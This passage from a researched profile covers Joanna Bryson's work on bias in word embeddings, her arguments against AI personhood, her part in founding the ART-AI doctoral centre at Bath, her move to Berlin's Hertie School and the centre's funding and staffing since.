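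That invented example gives the same result as the published study. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan used the names of 25 flowers and 25 insects, and 25 words for each attribute, with embeddings trained on 840 billion words of web text. They found an effect size of 1.50, and a random division of the target words would produce one that large about once in ten million tries. The original psychological study found an effect size of 1.35 among 32 people. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the first describes variation between words and the second describes variation between people.

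The test that found an uncontroversial preference for flowers also found that names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant words than names common among Black Americans, with an effect size of 1.41. Men's names were closer to words about careers, and women's to words about family. Some associations also matched facts about the world. The more strongly an occupation's name was associated with female words, the higher the share of women in that job in the United States, with a correlation of 0.90.

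Bryson concludes from this that meaning is just how people use words, so a machine that learns meaning also learns prejudice. This fits her view of AI as an artefact. The bias comes from human writing, and the people who deploy the system have to decide what to do about it.

Later researchers have criticised the test more than the finding. Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst showed in 2019 that it systematically overestimates bias, and that a researcher can change the result by choosing different attribute words. In 2021 Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared many embeddings with the systems built on them. They found no reliable relationship between an embedding's score and how biased the finished system was in tasks such as detecting hate speech, so a low score is poor evidence that a product is fair. Attempts to extend the test to models that represent whole sentences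 have had mixed results.

The paper nevertheless showed that a machine can learn measurable human prejudices from ordinary text, even if its programmer means no harm. It received a Frontiers of Science Award in 2025, eight years after publication.

### Bryson's position in 2025 and 2026

Bryson's recent work applies her old argument to offices and governments. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2025), she, Katie Evans and Scott Robbins object to calling the use of AI "collaboration". A machine may have much freedom in how it pursues a goal, but at least one human has chosen the goal, and that human may not be the user. For instance, a worker who thinks of a scheduling assistant as a teammate could forget that the employer or the software company decided what it should optimise.

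Bryson and Chris Schmitz, a doctoral student in public administration, have also proposed three conditions for using AI in a bureaucracy. There must be clear and just lines of human accountability. Staff whose work the AI supports must be able to check that it is functioning correctly. The AI must not make the bureaucracy less legitimate or less able to look after what the public has entrusted to it. Bryson points out that people design both governments and AI systems, so they can design both to be transparent.

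Bryson has become more categorical about AI personhood. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) replied to a correspondent who had read her 2010 and 2011 papers and wanted a technical protocol for recognising AI persons. She called those papers early work and referred the correspondent to later ones. She wrote that anything a company can manufacture and copy quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if the law gave it responsibility. The largest AI models are harder to copy, but she regards them as corporate infrastructure and does not consider corporations to be people either.

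Bryson also wrote that it is impossible to build an artefact that is a human's peer. In 2018 she had said that societies could make AI a moral agent or moral patient but shouldn't. These statements may be compatible, since a society can give such a status to something that isn't a human's equal. But the 2018 argument is easier to defend, because it would still hold if someone built a machine that looked very much like a peer.

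## Bryson's part in the centre, her move to Berlin and the leadership since

Bryson helped to set up ART-AI and was a co-investigator on its grant, in charge of outreach and public engagement. O'Neill was the principal investigator. Bryson left Bath at the end of January 2020, about five months after the first students arrived.

Outreach is an important part of ART-AI's plans. The centre hopes to help society benefit from better AI by raising awareness among the public and interested organisations, which it lists first, and by training graduates. In a November 2019 biography, Bryson wrote that she "still directs outreach and impact" for the centre, though she had already accepted her next job.

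### Seventeen years at Bath

Bryson came to Bath as a lecturer in October 2002, after a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Harvard. She founded the computer science department's AI research group, became a Reader in September 2010 and led the group from 2011 to 2015. She also ran the department's AI seminars from 2003 to 2017 and sat on the university's Senate and Council.

In August 2015 Bryson moved to Princeton, New Jersey, for family reasons, gave up most of her administrative work and reduced her post at Bath to 40 per cent, about two days a week. In her CV of July 2020, she gives August 2015 as the date of that reduction in one place and September 2016 as the start of part-time work in another. The dates probably differ because she spent the year in between on sabbatical at Princeton University, where she worked with Narayanan.

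Bryson was living in the United States when Bath announced the centre in February 2019 and when the first cohort arrived that September. That would have made it hard for her to run ART-AI from day to day, whatever she contributed to the idea. She co-taught a postgraduate course called Humans and Intelligent Machines that autumn, so some of the first students may have met her in class, but she was not the main supervisor of any of them. Her last doctoral student at Bath was Theodorou, who started in 2015 and finished in May 2019.

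### How much of the centre was her idea

Bryson goes further in the same CV, writing that the centre "derives from my research programme" and that she arranged many of its partners, including the Financial Conduct Authority, the Church of England, Google, DeepMind and Microsoft. The CV is meant to present her achievements, but parts of this account can be compared with other evidence.

The University of Bath named two of the five partners, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Church of England, in *Bath trains new generation of leaders in accountable responsible and transparent AI* (2019), the press release that launched the centre. It did not mention Google, DeepMind, Microsoft or Bryson, but it named only a few of more than 30 partners, so the omissions prove little. Mapping the Arts and Humanities lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft Research and the Church as partners in its directory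 entry *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI)*, last changed in July 2026.

It is harder to establish who brought them in. Bryson had contacts, since she had taken part in policy discussions for the Financial Conduct Authority by late 2019 and Google had appointed her to an advisory council before the centre opened. But other people at Bath have had contacts too. Darren Cosker, one of the centre's supervisors, has also worked for Microsoft since 2021, so Microsoft's name on a 2026 list is weak evidence about who recruited it in 2018 or 2019.

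ART-AI's partnership with the Church of England, which Bryson may have arranged, has been active and has lasted much longer than her own time at the centre. Malcolm Brown, then the Church's director of mission and public affairs, gave talks on ethics at ART-AI in its early days. He left the Church's staff in January 2025 but still sits on the centre's advisory board and teaches ethics to Bath's postgraduate AI students. In November 2026 ART-AI advertised a two-day event on AI, ethics and faith at Lambeth Palace, the Archbishop of Canterbury's London residence.

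Her claim about the research is partly right. ART-AI has transparency in its name and lists "Transparency and Intelligibility" first among its research themes. Bryson had worked on the subject for years. In 2017 the insurer AXA's research fund gave her €250,000 for work on responsible AI, and she used the money to study the limits of transparency in humanoid robots. Wortham and Theodorou wrote doctoral theses on transparency under her supervision, in 2018 and 2019.

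But she wasn't the only possible source of these ideas. Padget and De Vos had worked for more than a decade on rules that a program can check and explain. By 2017, Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist outside Bath, had grouped accountability, responsibility and transparency under the same acronym, ART. The centre's other themes include engineering applications and new AI methods, which Bryson influenced less.

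ART-AI's *Our Students* lists 61 people in the five cohorts from 2019 to 2023. Nine of their project titles mention transparency, explanation or interpretability (how far people can understand a model's workings). None of the nine is from the 2019 cohort, the only one to overlap with Bryson. Titles are a crude measure, since a thesis on medical robots may have a chapter on transparency, but they suggest that Bryson's research influenced the centre's stated purpose more than it influenced most students' projects.

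O'Neill was the principal investigator and answered to UKRI for the money, but that doesn't establish who first thought of the centre. Bryson put the initial investment at about £10 million, including contributions from partners and the university, which is plausible given that O'Neill reported £6.9 million from UKRI alone.

### Google's advisory council

Google appointed Bryson to its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in December 2018, two months before Bath announced ART-AI. The council had eight members from outside the company, and Bryson served unpaid. Google wanted the council's advice on difficult questions raised by its AI principles, such as how to use facial recognition and how to make machine learning fair.

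Google announced the council's members on 26 March 2019, and objections followed almost at once. Most concerned Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Google closed the council in early April, just over a week after announcing it.

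In her CV of June 2025, Bryson attributes the closure to an outcry over "the excessive diversity of its membership", a phrase she also used in 2020. The irony is presumably deliberate, since critics of technology companies usually ask for more diverse advice, and including James did widen the council's range of political opinion.

The petitioners thought that James's appointment treated hostility to transgender people as one legitimate view among others, on a body that was supposed to consider how AI affects vulnerable groups. They didn't object to disagreement as such, and Bryson's phrase leaves out their argument. But closing the council also removed the remaining advisers, some of whom might have pressed Google on harms to those groups.

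### The move to the Hertie School

Bryson became Professor of Ethics and Technology at the Hertie School, a private university in Berlin that specialises in public policy, on 1 February 2020. The move was a promotion from Reader to full professor, and the post included a role in expanding the school's new Centre for Digital Governance under its director, Gerhard Hammerschmid.

When the Hertie School (2020) announced Bryson's appointment, she said she was joining because governance had become so important to the further development of AI that it needed "a comprehensive approach". She wanted to test theories with her new colleagues, who studied how policies and governments work, and to be "better informed when I recommend policy". Bath also had social scientists, including Carmel and Larkin, who are on ART-AI's present management team. But the whole of Hertie focused on governance, and Bryson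 would no longer be working from a computer science department.

ART-AI held its official launch on 28 January 2020, in Bryson's last week as a Bath employee, and an event on the challenges of AI the next day. According to ART-AI's *2020 AI Challenge Day A Success* (2020), one talk placed responsibility on the humans who build, own and use the technology. That was very close to the position Bryson had taken since the 1990s.

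Around the same time, the centre published *Dr Joanna Bryson talks about the work of the new Centre*, which describes her in the present tense as outreach lead, a Reader at Bath and a professor at Hertie. The page is undated, but it appears on ART-AI's website between notices of the January events and a webinar recorded on 6 February, so the centre probably wrote it during the changeover. Bryson's own dates for the Bath and Hertie jobs do not overlap, so the page is not good evidence of a joint appointment.

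Bryson began her teaching in Berlin with a master's course on the governance and politics of AI. In 2021 and 2022, she and Helena Malikova, from the European Commission's competition department, also taught a project course on detecting market dominance in new digital sectors.

Bryson has also taken on many policy roles. The most substantial was with the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body that started work in 2020. Germany chose her as one of its first nine experts, and from January 2021 she was one of two founding co-chairs of a subcommittee on AI governance. She stayed with the partnership until July 2023. In April 2023 she joined Women4Ethical AI, a UNESCO group of women who advise on AI ethics, and that September she became an invited expert in a dialogue on AI, peace and security run by the UN's disarmament office and the Stockholm International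 Peace Research Institute.

Two of Bryson's advisory posts extend beyond 2026. She advises an EU-funded project to support democracy and governance in Ukraine until 2027, and sits on the ethics board of Estonia's centre of excellence in AI until 2031. She has also been affiliated with the Israel Public Policy Institute since 2023, but noted that as of January 2025 it hadn't asked her to do anything.

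Bryson has also had at least one formal connection with an ART-AI student since she left. Her June 2025 CV lists her as external examiner for Damian Ziubroniewicz's thesis on fairness in machine learning. British PhD candidates defend their thesis in an oral examination before one examiner from the university and one from outside. Ziubroniewicz joined in the first cohort, while Bryson was still at Bath, but she had been gone for about five years when he was examined. The thesis is dated October 2025, so either he was examined before the CV was written and then made corrections, or she had accepted the role but not yet carried it out.

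Her former students have kept closer links. Theodorou's 2025 paper with De Vos is one example. Another is a 2023 review of the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI, which Wortham wrote with Charles Radclyffe and Mafalda Ribeiro, a member of the first cohort.

### Outreach and leadership after 2020

By August 2026 ART-AI's management team no longer had an outreach lead. Hunter, who is responsible for partnerships and international relations, has the nearest equivalent role, but ART-AI does not describe him as Bryson's successor, and someone else may have held her title in between.

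Some of the work went to support staff. ART-AI announced in *Doctoral Training Coordinator Appointed* that Zoë Graham had joined on 1 April, evidently in 2020, two months after Bryson left. Graham had been an events officer elsewhere in the university. Her new duties included supporting students and building and maintaining networks with partners. She was not on the August 2026 staff list, which instead had Christina Squire as event coordinator.

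In December 2020, ten months after Bryson left, the centre also opened a general call for new collaborations, according to *ART-AI call for new partners and collaborators* (2020) from CAMERA, a Bath research centre for motion capture and related technology. The call is not evidence that existing partners had left. ART-AI had moved its events online within weeks of the launch because of the pandemic, and O'Neill wrote in autumn 2020 of hoping to meet more partners in person.

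O'Neill and Kiernan stayed in their posts at the top of the centre. It is less clear when each theme lead started, because O'Neill thanks the staff as a group in the published opening remarks, without naming them.

The advisory board has changed more visibly. Siddiqi has replaced its earlier chair, Clive Hollick, a businessman and member of the House of Lords who had served on the Lords select committee on AI. Seven other people have left the board, including Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna who, like Bryson, has written widely on the ethics of robots.

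### Funding after the last UKRI cohort

UKRI paid for five cohorts, and the last of them arrived in September 2023. A year later, O'Neill called those students "our final cohort" in ART-AI's annual report. They were not the last to join, though. The centre's student list has entries for two further years:

| Year of entry | Students listed | One of the five UKRI-funded cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 10 | Yes |
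| 2020 | 14 | Yes |
| 2021 | 16 | Yes |
| 2022 | 8 | Yes |
| 2023 | 13 | Yes |
| 2024 | 6 | No |
| 2025 | 7 | No |

These figures are not an exact record of admissions, since O'Neill welcomed 18 students in 2021 but the list has 16. The total of 61 for the first five years is still close to the 60 that Bath promised at the start, and the later groups are clearly smaller.

ART-AI doesn't name a funder for the students who arrived in 2024 and 2025. Five of the 13 work on brain-computer interfaces, rehabilitation robots or related neurotechnology, so research projects in that field may fund some of them. Others may have university scholarships or money from a partner.

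UKRI did not shortlist a successor to ART-AI led by O'Neill or any other member of the centre's present management team in its next competition for AI centres. It set aside another £117 million for centres that would admit students from the 2024–25 academic year. After panel meetings in April 2023, UKRI (2023) invited 32 teams to submit full proposals. The principal investigators on that shortlist included seven academics who led centres from the 2018 round, among them those at Bristol, Leeds and Swansea. UKRI published only the successful outlines, so the shortlist does not show whether Bath applied unsuccessfully or did not apply.

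The centre has therefore had to look elsewhere for funding, and has made this part of a manager's job. In April 2026 the University of Bath advertised for a second person to share the post with Kiernan (*Centre Manager CDT*, 2026). The new manager would work 21.9 hours a week, or about three days, for roughly 22 months. Besides helping to run the centre, they would "pursue additional funding" and develop relationships with partners that might lead to more.

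The students who started in 2023 are on four-year programmes, which should end in autumn 2027, and Bryson's CV also gives 2027 as the end of the grant. Under the contract, a manager who started in June 2026 would stay until about April 2028, long enough to see the last UKRI-funded students through any delays. But if the later entrants also take four years, the 2024 group will finish in autumn 2028 and the 2025 group in autumn 2029. Applications for the job closed on 14 April. In August, ART-AI's staff list still named Kiernan as the only centre manager.
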